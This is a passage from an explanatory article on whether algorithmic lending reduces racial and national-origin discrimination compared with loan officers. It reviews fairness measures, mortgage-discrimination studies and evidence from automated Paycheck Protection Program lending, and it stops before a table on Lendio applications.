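# Can Algorithmic Lending Reduce Discrimination Compared with Human Loan Officers? How Models Inherit Bias from Past Decisions, and When Repayment Data Correct It

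## How loans are decided and what the self-correction claim says

Algorithmic lending is the use of software to decide or help decide who receives a loan and on what terms. The software estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, usually with a statistical model the lender has fitted to records of earlier loans. Before such models existed, loan officers made this judgment, and many still do. The term "loan officer" covers any employee who judges applications, including those called underwriters, examiners or evaluators. By 2021, machine learning models effectively decided tens of thousands of applications from consumers and small businesses every week, according to *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), a market review by the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab.

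Loan officers can discriminate, and their past decisions make up much of the data lenders use to build models. Some economists and advocates expect the bias that models inherit from loan officers to shrink or disappear as lenders train the models on better evidence about who repays. Some regulators and legal scholars fear that models will preserve the bias and apply it on a larger scale.

### From application form to decision

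Suppose Rosa, a self-employed electrician who moved to the United States as an adult, applies for $8,000 to buy a van. She enters her income, occupation, rent and the purpose of the loan on a form and lets the lender obtain her credit record, which lists her earlier debts and whether she paid them on time. A loan officer reads the file and may also meet Rosa, ask about a month with no earnings, and form an impression of how steady her work is. The lender's policy limits what the officer may approve, but the officer has discretion within those limits, and two officers can reach different decisions on the same file. If Rosa gets the loan, the lender later learns whether she repays it. Lenders often record a default once a borrower is 90 days or more behind on payments, though the definition varies between datasets.

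A lender that uses a model converts Rosa's form and credit record into a row of numbers called features, such as her monthly income or her count of missed payments. An article from Imperial College London on mortgage approvals lists income, job security and previous borrowing as typical inputs. To build the model, the lender gathers the rows of past applicants and gives each one a label, the recorded result that the model has to predict. Training adjusts the model's internal settings until its predictions are as close as possible to the labels. The finished model turns Rosa's row into a single estimate, such as a 50% chance of default.

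The lender then compares that estimate with a cut-off and lends to applicants who meet it. Many lenders use a credit score for this, which the Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* describes as the output of a mathematical model that draws on payment history and current loans. Automated underwriting is software that uses the applicant's recorded data to make this decision or recommend one to an officer.

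A lender chooses the label, which is the outcome a model is trained to predict. It can be whether an officer approved the applicant, whether the borrower defaulted, or how much profit the loan earned. A model trained on approvals predicts what officers would decide, whereas a model trained on defaults predicts whether borrowers will repay, though its data cover only applicants who were given loans. As loans mature, the lender can add their outcomes to the data and retrain the model. Without retraining, an ordinary scoring model stays the same, however many of its borrowers repay.

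### Kinds of bias and discrimination

Suppose now that the officer rejects Rosa but approves a native-born electrician with an identical file. The officer may prefer not to lend to immigrants, whatever their repayment record. This is preference-based bias, which economists also call taste-based discrimination. It costs the lender money. *Fintech, AI, and discrimination*, a defence of algorithmic lending by the think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, makes the same point about hiring.

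Or the officer may have no dislike of immigrants but believe that they default more often. This is belief-based bias. The officer is wrong about the group if immigrants repay as well as anyone else, and may be wrong about Rosa even if immigrants do default more often on average. Statistical discrimination means using group membership, or a stand-in such as a postcode, to estimate one person's risk. It can do lasting damage even when the average is accurate. The Entrepreneurs Network describes a cycle in which lenders charge the safest members of a group too much, those members stop applying, the average quality of the remaining applicants falls, and lenders charge more again.

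Both kinds of bias can also favour a group. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022), a study of human evaluators on an online micro-lending platform, found both preference-based and belief-based bias in favour of women.

Under the law, discrimination depends less on the officer's motive than on how the lender treated applicants and with what effect. Disparate treatment means treating applicants with the same risk factors differently because of a protected trait, such as race, sex or national origin. If Rosa's national origin explains her rejection, the officer cannot defend it by showing that the belief about her group was accurate. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face burdens a protected group more, without sufficient justification. A requirement that every applicant have ten years of American credit history doesn't mention birthplace, but it shuts out Rosa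 and many other immigrants.

The bank regulator FDIC (2024) listed three ways of proving lending discrimination that US courts had recognised: overt evidence of disparate treatment, comparative evidence of it (such as comparing Rosa's file with the other electrician's), and evidence of disparate impact. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) describes how a disparate-impact case proceeds. The plaintiff identifies a specific practice that produces a statistically significant disparity. The lender must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate objective, and courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a sufficient objective.

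Part of this law is now in dispute. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a central US statute on credit discrimination. The change removed the "effects test" and stated that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). On 29 October, Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations had sued in federal court to challenge the change.

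### Three measures of fairness

Researchers compare groups with several measures, which can give different results for the same set of decisions. In the invented example below, a model scores ten native-born and ten immigrant applicants, and the lender approves anyone with a predicted default risk below 30%. The example uses higher risks than most lenders would tolerate to keep the counts small.

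| Group | Predicted risk of default | Decision | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born | 25% | Approve | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Native-born | 50% | Reject | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Immigrant | 25% | Approve | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Immigrant | 50% | Reject | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The approval gap is the difference between the groups' approval rates, regardless of which applicants would repay. The lender approves 8 of 10 native-born applicants and 4 of 10 immigrants, so the gap is 80% − 40% = 40 percentage points.

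The true positive rate gap is the difference between groups' approval rates, counting only applicants who would repay. The lender approves six of the seven native-born applicants who would repay (86%) and three of the six immigrants who would repay (50%), so the gap is about 36 points. Rosa is one of the three immigrants who would have repaid but were denied loans. Computer scientists call a gap of zero "equal opportunity".

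A model is calibrated if, among applicants with the same predicted risk, the recorded outcome rate is the same in every group. At a predicted risk of 25%, 2 of 8 native-born applicants and 1 of 4 immigrants would default, or 25% of each group. At 50%, 1 of 2 native-born applicants and 3 of 6 immigrants would default. The model is perfectly calibrated, so a given predicted risk means the same thing in both groups.

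So a model can be calibrated and still turn away half of the immigrants who would have repaid. Overall default rates in the table differ by only ten points (30% against 40%), but the model gives most of the immigrants scores that the cut-off excludes, both those who would repay and those who would default. Public argument about "bias" often mixes up these measures. The Entrepreneurs Network quotes Chris Stucchio and Lisa Mahapatra, who argue that ordinary people use "bias" to mean refusing borrowers who would have repaid, while the media use it to mean giving a group fewer loans, whether or not its members would repay. The first meaning is close to a gap in true positive rates, and the second to a gap in approval rates.

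A real lender could not complete the table because it would see repayment outcomes only for the twelve applicants it approved. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

### The claim and the counterclaim

Thomas Philippon states the optimistic view most exactly in *On fintech and financial inclusion* (2020). In his model, each applicant has a true credit quality that the lender cannot observe. The lender starts from a belief about the average quality of the applicant's group, then adjusts its estimate towards what the applicant's own data show. The size of the adjustment depends on the precision of the data, which is the inverse of their variance, so noisy data change the estimate little.

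Philippon then supposes that the engineers of an online lender share the loan officers' prejudice and build it into the algorithm. He calls this assumption "arguably" extreme and unrealistic, but it makes a useful test. The algorithm identifies minority applicants through indirect clues and starts from an average that is too low by an amount δ. After it has taken the data into account, the average remaining error is

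δ × τ₀ / (τ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂)

Here τ₀ measures how tightly people cluster around their group's average, τ₁ is the precision of a standard credit score, and τ₂ is the precision of newer data, such as browsing history. Suppose the prejudice lowers the starting estimate for immigrants like Rosa by 20 points, and τ₀ and τ₁ both equal 1. With no new data, the average error is 10 points. If τ₂ is 2, it falls to 5, and if τ₂ is 8, it falls to 2. The error shrinks because the starting estimate carries less weight, even though the prejudice still lowers that estimate by 20 points.

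A smaller error does not by itself make the algorithm better for minorities than an officer. Officers have information of their own from meeting applicants, with precision τᵤ. The law also forbids them to use group membership, which in Philippon's model helps a minority with lower average credit quality, because the officer has to start from the average of the whole population. Call the difference between the population's average and the minority's average d. The prejudiced algorithm treats the average minority applicant better than the prejudiced officer does only if

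δ × (τ₂ − τᵤ) / (τ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) > d

With δ at 20, d at 5 and the other precisions at 1, the officer and the algorithm are equally good for the minority when τ₂ is 2. The officer is better below that value and the algorithm is better above it. Philippon assumes that d is smaller than δ, meaning that the law has not fully offset the prejudice. Under that assumption, a sufficiently precise algorithm is always better for the minority.

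Nothing in these equations depends on time. Bias shrinks when the data become more precise, so time helps only if it brings better data. The Imperial College London article connects the two by expecting that a system's decisions "should become increasingly accurate" as more data arrive. It also warns that algorithms learn from historical human decisions and so risk taking on human biases. Together, these statements suggest a model that starts out biased and improves with experience, but the article does not make that claim. It concludes that machine learning reflects existing inequities.

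The formal argument also differs from the popular one in where the prejudice lies. In Philippon's model, the lender starts with a prejudiced belief and corrects it using data that are free of prejudice. In the popular version, the prejudice is already in the training records, so an algorithm would have to correct the bias using the same records that contain it.

Supporters also appeal to profit. Fortune (2019) wrote in a report on mortgage lending that "algorithms are programmed not to leave money on the table," and a lender that rejects Rosa out of prejudice gives up profit. The Entrepreneurs Network adds that banks with unbiased algorithms should take market share from biased rivals, though it grants that competition does not remove statistical discrimination based on accurate averages. Dobbie, Liberman, Paravisini and a co-author studied a lender whose examiners were biased against immigrant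 and older applicants. They concluded that a decision rule based on machine learning predictions of long-run profit could raise profits and eliminate the bias.

Charles Randell, then chair of the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, took the opposing view. Randell (2018) said that people must make sure that machines do not just "automate and intensify unacceptable human biases that created the data of the past". He wanted firms to check outcomes closely, because some machine learning systems reach results by processes that nobody can fully replicate or explain. But in the same speech he credited British firms with using transaction data to find creditworthy customers whom traditional scoring excluded because of irregular earnings or long periods of renting. Philippon quotes a warning by the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst that careless data mining can "inherit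 the prejudice of prior decision makers" and even worsen existing inequalities.

### The premises of the self-correction claim

The optimistic argument is that replacing loan officers with a model removes some discrimination at once, and that repayment data gradually remove whatever bias the model has inherited. Either claim could be true without the other. The full argument needs six premises.

1. Loan officers discriminate. If they did not, a model would have no discrimination to reduce and no bias to inherit.
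2. A model removes their discretion. If an officer can overrule Rosa's score, or decide what goes into her file, the officer's bias can still reach the decision.
3. The model learns from repayment and not from the officers' verdicts. A model that predicts approvals becomes a better imitation of the officers as its data grow, bias included.
4. New loans keep supplying evidence. If the model underrates applicants like Rosa, only loans to such applicants can show the mistake.
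5. The default record measures every group equally well. If lenders record the same late payment as a default more often for immigrants, the record has label bias, and a model can predict it perfectly while misjudging the borrowers.
6. The data describe every group equally well. If credit files contain less information about immigrants, the model cannot separate Rosa from riskier applicants whose files look like hers, even when every recorded default is correct.

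## How much loan officers discriminate, and how it is measured

Automation can remove only as much discrimination as loan officers practise. Raw denial rates measure this poorly. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) reports that US lenders denied 18% of Black and 8% of White mortgage applicants in 2018 and 2019, but the Black applicants also had lower credit scores and smaller down payments on average. To separate discrimination from such differences, researchers compare denial rates after adjusting for risk, compare how loans to different groups turn out, or send lenders enquiries from matched or fictitious clients.

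### Denial rates adjusted for risk

To adjust for risk, researchers collect the facts that lenders had about each applicant and fit a regression, an equation that estimates how much each fact changes the chance of denial. The unexplained gap is the difference in denial rates that remains between groups of applicants with the same recorded facts.

*Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992) applied this method to mortgage applications from 1990. In public data for that year, lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as White applicants. Lenders responded that the data left out credit histories and other facts they relied on. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston therefore asked local lenders for those facts on every conventional mortgage application from a Black or Hispanic person and on a random sample of 3,300 from White applicants.

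The new facts explained a large part of the difference. Lenders denied minority applicants 2.7 times as often as White applicants before adjusting for them, and about 1.6 times as often after. Minority applicants with the same finances, employment and property as the White applicants would have been denied 17% of the time, compared with 11% for the White applicants, a gap of 6 percentage points. Bhutta and colleagues put the gap in the version published in 1996 at about 8 points.

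The gap in the Boston data also appears to have arisen among applicants with imperfect files. Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with unblemished files, but fewer than 20% of all borrowers had such files. More than half of the applications exceeded at least one of the usual limits on housing costs or total debt relative to income. An officer could excuse a flaw by citing a compensating factor, such as large savings or good career prospects, and Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders seemed more willing to overlook flaws in White applicants' files. Because most files had some flaw, nearly every refusal looked legitimate on its own, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers pooled applications from many lenders.

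An unexplained gap can overstate discrimination if the lender used facts that the researcher lacks. It can also understate discrimination, because the recorded facts may reflect unequal treatment. Suppose a lender's staff help White applicants document every source of income but do less for Black applicants. The Black applicants' debts will then look larger relative to their recorded income, and a researcher who adjusts for that ratio will count the resulting denials as justified. The method also misses people whom staff discourage from applying.

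Critics of the Boston study objected that it omitted variables, used a poorly specified model, contained data errors and ignored racial differences in foreclosures. Browne replied in *Mortgage Lending in Boston?* that race still affected the chance of getting a mortgage after she took into account the concerns of some of the strongest critics.

### The outcome test and the problem of averages

The objection about foreclosures uses a different test for discrimination. If lenders demand more of minority applicants, those they approve should be safer borrowers and default less. Gary Becker, who founded the economic theory of discrimination, was among the critics who raised this point against the Boston study. According to Tootell, one of the study's co-authors, these critics believed that a quick look at default rates would explain how lenders had treated minorities. In older US studies, Black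 mortgage borrowers had defaulted slightly more often than White borrowers with similar records, which seemed to clear the lenders of discrimination.

Average default rates cannot settle the matter, as an invented example shows. A lender approves everyone with at least a 76% chance of repaying. Among the approved applicants in group A, half have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 76% chance. In group B, half have an 80% chance and half have a 76% chance. The average repayment rates are

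Group A: (95% + 76%) / 2 = 85.5%

Group B: (80% + 76%) / 2 = 78%

The lender held both groups to the same standard, but group B defaults more often (22% against 14.5%) because group A contains many very safe applicants whom any lender would approve. Someone who compared only the average default rates would wrongly conclude that the lender was lenient with group B.

Suppose the lender does discriminate and requires an 80% chance of repayment from group B alone. Group B's default rate falls to 20%, which is still above group A's 14.5%. Judged by these averages, the lender still appears lenient towards group B, although it now rejects members of group B who are exactly as safe as people it approves in group A. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem, because the averages include borrowers who are far from the margin between approval and rejection.

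Becker's outcome test avoids the problem by comparing only marginal applicants, those the lender barely approves or barely rejects. In the discriminatory version of the example, the marginal borrower has an 80% chance of repaying in group B and a 76% chance in group A. The lender therefore requires applicants from group B to be four percentage points more likely to repay.

Lenders don't record which applicants were marginal. One solution is to compare officers who differ in strictness. Suppose a lender assigns applicants at random to a strict officer or a lenient one, and each officer sees 100 native-born and 100 immigrant applicants.

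| Applicants | Officer | Approved | Repaid | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born | Strict | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Native-born | Lenient | 60 | 52 | 87% |
| Immigrant | Strict | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Immigrant | Lenient | 60 | 54 | 90% |

The lenient officer makes ten more loans to each group than the strict officer. Of these extra borrowers, seven of the native-born and nine of the immigrants repay. The marginal immigrant is much more likely to repay than the marginal native-born applicant, which indicates bias against immigrants, even though the strict officer's borrowers repay at the same rate in both groups. The calculation works only if the two officers see similar applicants and the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict officer approves.

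In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2019) used differences between examiners in this way at the British high-cost lender mentioned earlier. They found far more bias among borderline applicants than a comparison of averages suggested.

The outcome test detects both preference-based bias and mistaken beliefs but cannot distinguish between them, since either one leads an officer to reject good borrowers. It misses statistical discrimination based on accurate beliefs. Rejecting Rosa because of an accurate average for immigrants is disparate treatment, but the officer may still pass the test by applying the same cutoff for expected risk to marginal immigrant and native-born applicants.

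The test also requires an outcome that measures what the lender gains from a loan. Bhutta and colleagues decided against using it for US mortgages partly because they had no data on the profit from each loan and defaults are a poor substitute. Government programmes guarantee much of the credit risk, and groups differ in how quickly they prepay their loans.

### Audits with fictitious clients

In an audit, researchers present a lender with two clients who differ only in a trait such as race and record how the lender treats each. Because the researchers control what the lender sees, hidden differences in risk cannot explain the result.

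In-person audits use trained actors, and critics led by the economist James Heckman have argued that two actors may differ in more than race. Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016), in *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, avoided this problem by emailing mortgage loan originators across the United States. Originators are licensed salespeople who advise clients and help them apply, while a separate employee, the underwriter, decides whether to approve the loan. Each originator received two enquiries with similar but not identical wording. The researchers signalled race through names common among either Black or White Americans, and randomly varied whether the client reported a high credit score (700 to 750), a low one (600 to 650) or none.

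The researchers measured net discrimination by subtracting the share of originators who answered only the Black client from the share who answered only the White client. The difference was 1.8 percentage points. Credit scores mattered more. By the same measure, originators favored clients with a high score over clients who reported no score by 8.5 points. A name associated with Black Americans reduced the chance of a reply about as much as a credit score 71 points lower. Originators also gave White clients more details about loans and were more likely to send them a follow-up message.

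This is strong evidence of unequal treatment at first contact, but it cannot be converted into a gap in approvals, because the fictitious clients never applied and originators do not approve or deny loans. Real borrowers can also avoid lenders who ignore them, whereas the researchers chose originators at random. An audit also cannot identify the motive, since an originator who dislikes Black clients and one who expects them to be riskier may both leave the email unanswered.

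### US mortgage decisions in 2018 and 2019

The most detailed recent estimate comes from Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (*Journal of Finance*, 2025), who used confidential records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. From 2018 these records included credit scores, the ratio of debt payments to income and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. They also included the recommendation of the automated underwriting software run by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-backed companies that buy mortgages, or by the Federal Housing Administration, which insures them. The software is not allowed to use race, ethnicity or stand-ins such as neighbourhood.

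The researchers analysed nearly nine million applications for standard 30-year fixed-rate loans. The average credit score was 685 for Black applicants and 726 for White applicants. The software did not recommend approval for 14% of Black applicants and 5% of White applicants. Lenders can depart from its recommendation by applying stricter standards or excusing a flaw. They denied about 7% of the applications that the software had recommended for approval and approved about 40% of those it had not.

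The table gives the difference in denial rates between each group and White applicants, in percentage points.

| What the researchers adjusted for | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's decision, no adjustment | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lender's decision, adjusted for the software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lender's decision, full adjustment | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Software's recommendation, adjusted for the recorded risk factors | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

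The full adjustment compares applicants at the same lender who had the same software recommendation and similar credit scores, debts, down payments, incomes and loan amounts. It also accounts for the county, the month and whether there was a co-applicant. The remaining gap appeared both among applications the software had accepted and among those it had not, so officers were more likely to overrule the software to reject a minority applicant and to approve a White one.

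The software in the last row does not receive data on applicants' race, so its 1.5-point gap for Black applicants must come from risk factors that the researchers could not see, such as cash reserves. If lenders are stricter than the software about those factors, they will deny more Black applicants even without considering race.

Bhutta and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing lenders. If Black applicants have smaller cash reserves on average, a lender that largely ignores reserves will produce almost no unexplained gap. A lender that requires large reserves will deny a larger share of both groups, with a bigger increase for Black applicants. The gap should therefore grow with a lender's strictness, which the researchers measured by how often it denied White applicants with the same recorded facts.

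Among the 100 largest lenders, stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps, with correlations of 0.63 for Black applicants, 0.50 for Hispanic applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants. The gap for Black applicants averaged 0.7 points among the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points among the strictest third. The strict lenders did not seem to attract riskier applicants. Their loans performed better, even among borrowers with similar recorded risk, so at least some of their extra standards identified risk. The researchers concluded that hidden risk factors account for at least part of the unexplained gap, and that the estimate of 1 to 2 points therefore overstates disparate treatment.

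The strictness test does not rule out discrimination, however. If officers discriminate mainly in borderline cases, as the Boston data suggested, strict lenders may have larger gaps because they treat more files as borderline. Hidden risk is also a weaker explanation for Hispanic and Asian applicants, since the software found almost no difference of this kind for them. For hidden risk to explain their gaps, it would have to involve factors that arise after the software has run. Lenders did often say they had denied these applicants because an application was incomplete or because they could not verify information.

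An application file may be incomplete because the lender gave the applicant less help. In a national survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to report having to redo paperwork because of processing delays. They were also 4 to 5 points more likely to report that their closing date, when the loan is finalised, was postponed. Because the survey left out applicants who did not get a mortgage, it cannot show how many people lost a loan through poor service.

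Several other checks did not point to prejudice as the main cause. The unexplained gap for Black applicants was about 2 points larger at fintech lenders, which automate more of the process, than at other lenders. It was no larger where a few lenders dominated the market. It was slightly larger in areas with more racially charged internet searches, but so was the software's gap, which suggests that hidden risk differed more in those areas. The researchers also found no consistent sign that lenders discouraged minorities from applying after an initial credit check or understated minority borrowers' incomes.

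### Why other estimates differ

Marco Giacoletti, Rawley Heimer and Edison Yu originally argued for a larger effect in *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination*, which compared decisions on US mortgage applications at different times of the month from 1994 to 2018. Staff who must meet monthly quotas have less room for subjective judgment as the deadline approaches, while the mix of applicants stays the same. The researchers reasoned that if Black applicants do better at the end of the month, subjective judgment must have held them back earlier. They estimated that discrimination lowered Black applicants' approval rates by 3.5% to 5%, at least half of the observed gap. Bhutta and colleagues pointed out that the observed gap, about 7 points, was not adjusted for credit scores, debt relative to income or down payments.

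*Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes* (Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu, 2026) supersedes the earlier paper, according to the Philadelphia Fed, which published both. Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu used data from 2018 to 2022 and adjusted for credit scores, other risk factors and the software's recommendation. They found an unexplained approval gap for Black applicants of 2.4 points in the first week of the month, about 1.6 in the middle weeks and roughly zero in the last week, when lenders finalise about half of all loans.

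The new estimate is close to that of Bhutta and colleagues, but researchers now disagree about the cause. Giacoletti and colleagues mainly credit the incentives of originators, whose pay and job security depend on how many loans they complete each month. Black applicants more often have problems with paperwork or appraisals and errors in their credit records, and an originator who is short of the target has more reason to resolve them. The gap narrowed by a further 0.5 to 1 point when an originator had completed fewer loans than most colleagues in the previous month.

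Whether this is discrimination depends on what originators do earlier in the month. An originator who promptly fixes a paperwork problem for a White applicant but puts off the same problem for a Black applicant is engaging in disparate treatment. Handling easy files first, regardless of race, is not disparate treatment, even if Black applicants wait longer as a result. The lending records do not show how much help each applicant received.

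Another difficulty is that the records give the closing date for approved loans, not the approval date. Borrowers often prefer to close at the end of the month because it reduces the interest due at closing, so approvals cluster there, but denials don't necessarily. An example from the paper shows how this clustering alone can narrow the gap in approval rates. A lender approves 100 of 160 Black applicants (62.5%) and 700 of 840 White applicants (83.3%), a gap of 20.8 points. If it then makes 30% more loans to each group and denies as many people in each as before, the gap falls to 18.2 points, although Black borrowers' share of loans has not changed.

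The researchers answer that Black borrowers' share of loans rises at the end of the month, by 5% to 7% in relative terms. They also found that Black applicants were no more responsive than others to the interest they could save by closing late, and they estimate that borrowers' preferences explain less than half of the change. Loans made to Black borrowers in the last week performed relatively well, which the researchers take as a sign that lenders had been turning away good borrowers earlier in the month. That comparison uses average performance, so it does not measure how risky the marginal borrowers were.

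Economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, found somewhat larger gaps in the same two years of data that Bhutta and colleagues used. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, adjusted only for credit score, debt relative to income, the loan's size relative to the property's value, and the lender. They left out factors that only some lenders use, because including them could hide part of the racial gap. They suggest that their results indicate an upper bound on the effect of discrimination across the market, although they were not testing for it.

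The table compares the unexplained gaps, in percentage points.

| Study | Applications | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munnell and colleagues | Boston, 1990 | 6 (Black and Hispanic combined) | | |
| Bhutta and colleagues | Standard 30-year loans assessed by software, 2018–2019 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Lewis-Faupel and Tenev | Nearly all home mortgages, 2018–2019 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
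| Lewis-Faupel and Tenev | Standard purchase loans, 2018–2019 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Giacoletti and colleagues | 2018–2022, first week of the month | 2.4 | – | – |
| Giacoletti and colleagues | 2018–2022, last week of the month | about 0 | – | – |

Recent estimates vary largely because they adjust for different factors. Those that don't adjust for credit scores are far higher, such as the 7 to 10 points reported by Bartlett and co-authors in 2022. The types of loans included also matter. When Lewis-Faupel and Tenev consider only standard purchase loans, the gap for Black applicants falls from 3.6 to 2.7 points. The 2.7-point estimate compares applicants within the same lender. Without that comparison, the gap is 3.2 points, possibly in part because minority applicants go more often to lenders with higher standards. This would make credit harder for them to get even if every lender treated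 its own applicants equally.

Accounting for omitted risk factors could still shrink these gaps. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev calculated how strong an omitted factor would have to be to eliminate them, using results that did not account for differences between lenders. A factor that predicted both denial and race as strongly as credit score does would not eliminate the gap for Black applicants, but one twice as strong would. A single omitted factor of ordinary strength is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Several weaker factors together might, and the software's recommendation, which Lewis-Faupel and Tenev did not use, captures some of them.

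The fall since the Boston study is harder to interpret. Bhutta and colleagues attribute it to better compliance with fair-lending law rather than to differences in method, since both studies used detailed information on applicants. They also note that automated underwriting spread between the two studies. But the Boston figure comes from a single metropolitan area, so it may not represent the whole country in 1990.

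### How much automation could remove

For US mortgages, these results leave limited room for improvement at the point of decision. In the data of Bhutta and colleagues, denial rates for Black and White applicants differed by 9 percentage points, and unequal treatment by officers accounts for at most about 2 of those points. The software's recommended denial rates differed by 8.5 points. If every lender had followed the software, denial rates would have fallen from 18% to 14% for Black applicants and from 8% to 5% for White applicants, but the gap would have barely changed. Even these lower denial rates are optimistic, because the software makes its recommendation before the lender has verified the applicant's income and had the property appraised.

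Algorithms may reduce discrimination more where loan officers have more freedom. Bhutta and colleagues stress that regulators may watch the US mortgage market unusually closely, and nearly 90% of the standard applications in their study had already gone through one of the three main software systems. At the British high-cost lender, by contrast, examiners decided on the spot after little contact with the applicant, and the outcome test showed substantial bias. Where officers favour a group, as the evaluators on the micro-lending platform favoured women, removing the bias would reduce that group's access to loans.

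## What happened when lenders automated their decisions

Replacing a loan officer with software removes the officer's discretion, so an officer who dislikes immigrants can no longer act on that dislike. It may also change how well the lender predicts who will repay. Removing discretion takes effect immediately and requires no learning. Better prediction depends on the model and its data, and only this effect bears on the claim that a model gradually loses the bias it inherited.

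Automation can remove a loan officer's discretion, and it can also change the policy for approving loans. Suppose a lender's written policy would approve 60 of every 100 immigrant applicants, but the officer rejects ten of those 60 out of dislike. The lender first has software apply the written policy, and later replaces the policy with a model that better predicts which borrowers will repay.

| How the lender decides | Immigrants approved, out of 100 | Approved immigrants who repay |
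|---|---|---|
| Biased officer | 50 | 40 |
| Software applying the written policy | 60 | 48 |
| Better model | 60 | 54 |

After the switch to software, eight more immigrants who repay get loans, although nobody has improved the policy. With the better model, another six do, and the approval rate stays the same. Someone who compared only the officer with the final model could easily credit the whole gain of 14 to the model's intelligence.

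### Pandemic loans without credit risk

The clearest evidence about discretion comes from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which the US government created in March 2020 to support small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications, but the government guaranteed every loan in full. A formula set each loan at 2.5 times the firm's monthly payroll, and the interest rate was the same for everyone. Lenders therefore had no reason to predict defaults, but they had to choose which applications to process because some lenders received 100 or 1,000 times their usual number.

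In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) analysed 4.2 million of these loans. Most records did not give the owner's race, so the researchers estimated it from names, locations and industries. Among owners who had reported their race, 84% of those the method classed as Black had identified as Black. Bank staff could make similar guesses from an applicant's name, and they also received colour copies of driving licences.

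The share of loans that went to Black-owned firms varied widely between types of lender.

| Type of lender | Share of its loans that went to Black-owned firms |
|---|---|
| Small banks | 3.3% |
| Large banks | 5.3% |
| The four largest banks | 6.2% |
| Community development lenders | 10.6% |
| Fintech lenders | 26.5% |

Fintech lenders made 17.4% of the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned firms. Apart from community lenders, which exist to serve disadvantaged areas, the more automated types of lender made a larger share of their loans to Black-owned firms. Fintech lenders had automated the whole process, while staff at many small banks still handled applications by hand.

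Prejudice is only one possible reason for this pattern. Lenders earned a fee of 5% on loans of up to $350,000. The average loan to a Black-owned firm, $24,315, therefore brought in about $1,200, compared with about $5,500 for the average loan to a White-owned firm, $110,317. A bank that processed both by hand had good reason to start with the larger one. Automation lowers the cost of processing each loan, which makes small loans worthwhile. Online lenders can also reach neighbourhoods with few bank branches.

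Howell and colleagues found that Black-owned firms were 39.7 percentage points more likely than other firms to get their loan from a fintech lender. The difference was 26 points among loans approved in the same week, and 12.1 points when the firms also had similar loan sizes, locations, industries and legal forms. Small and medium-sized banks accounted for most of the remaining difference, and the four largest banks for almost none of it.

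Firms that borrow from fintech lenders may still differ from other firms in unmeasured ways, so the researchers looked at 20 small and medium-sized banks that automated partway through the programme by hiring companies such as Biz2Credit. Biz2Credit's software read the applicant's tax filings, checked for fraud and eligibility, and made a decision. Applicants saw the same bank website as before, so the switch gave them no obvious reason to apply more or less often.

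At the average automating bank, the share of loans going to Black-owned firms rose from 4.4% before the switch to 12% after it. Part of that rise could reflect changes over time at all banks. To remove it, the researchers compared the 20 banks with nearly 4,000 others that had not automated:

Effect of automation = change at automating banks − change at other banks over the same period

The share rose by 6 percentage points, or 4.3 after adjusting for loan size, location and other characteristics of the firm. Even the smaller rise nearly doubled the original share. The two groups of banks had followed similar trends in the three months before the switch, and weekly data showed a clear jump soon after it. The software cannot have learned from repayment in that time, because borrowers had six months to spend the money and then another ten months before any repayment was due.

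The increase was matched by a fall in the share of loans going to White-owned firms, which dropped by 6 points after the same adjustments. The shares going to Hispanic-owned and Asian-owned firms rose by just under 1 point each. A bank that can process more applications may lend to more White-owned firms than before even as their share falls.

### Signs of prejudice in the pandemic programme

If dislike of Black owners explains part of the effect, automation should have a larger effect where such dislike is more common. Howell and colleagues used six local measures of hostility towards Black Americans, including racially charged internet searches, survey attitudes, tests of implicit bias and residential segregation. The effect was larger in more hostile areas on all six measures, and the difference was statistically significant on four. On the implicit-bias measure, the effect was about 20%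 larger in areas one standard deviation above the average.

Local hostility may be correlated with other features of an area, such as how many bank branches it has. The researchers found that Black residents' education and income did not explain the pattern across lenders, but they describe their evidence of preference-based discrimination as suggestive. Bias based on beliefs about repayment is an unlikely alternative explanation, because the lenders faced no credit risk.

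Applications made through Lendio, an online marketplace, provide a more direct test. Lendio checked that each application was complete and forwarded it to one or two of about 300 lenders. Applicants could not choose the lender. Lendio's executives said the choice was random among applications that met the lenders' criteria for loan size, location and capacity. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between Black-owned firms and similar firms whose applications went to the same lenders.

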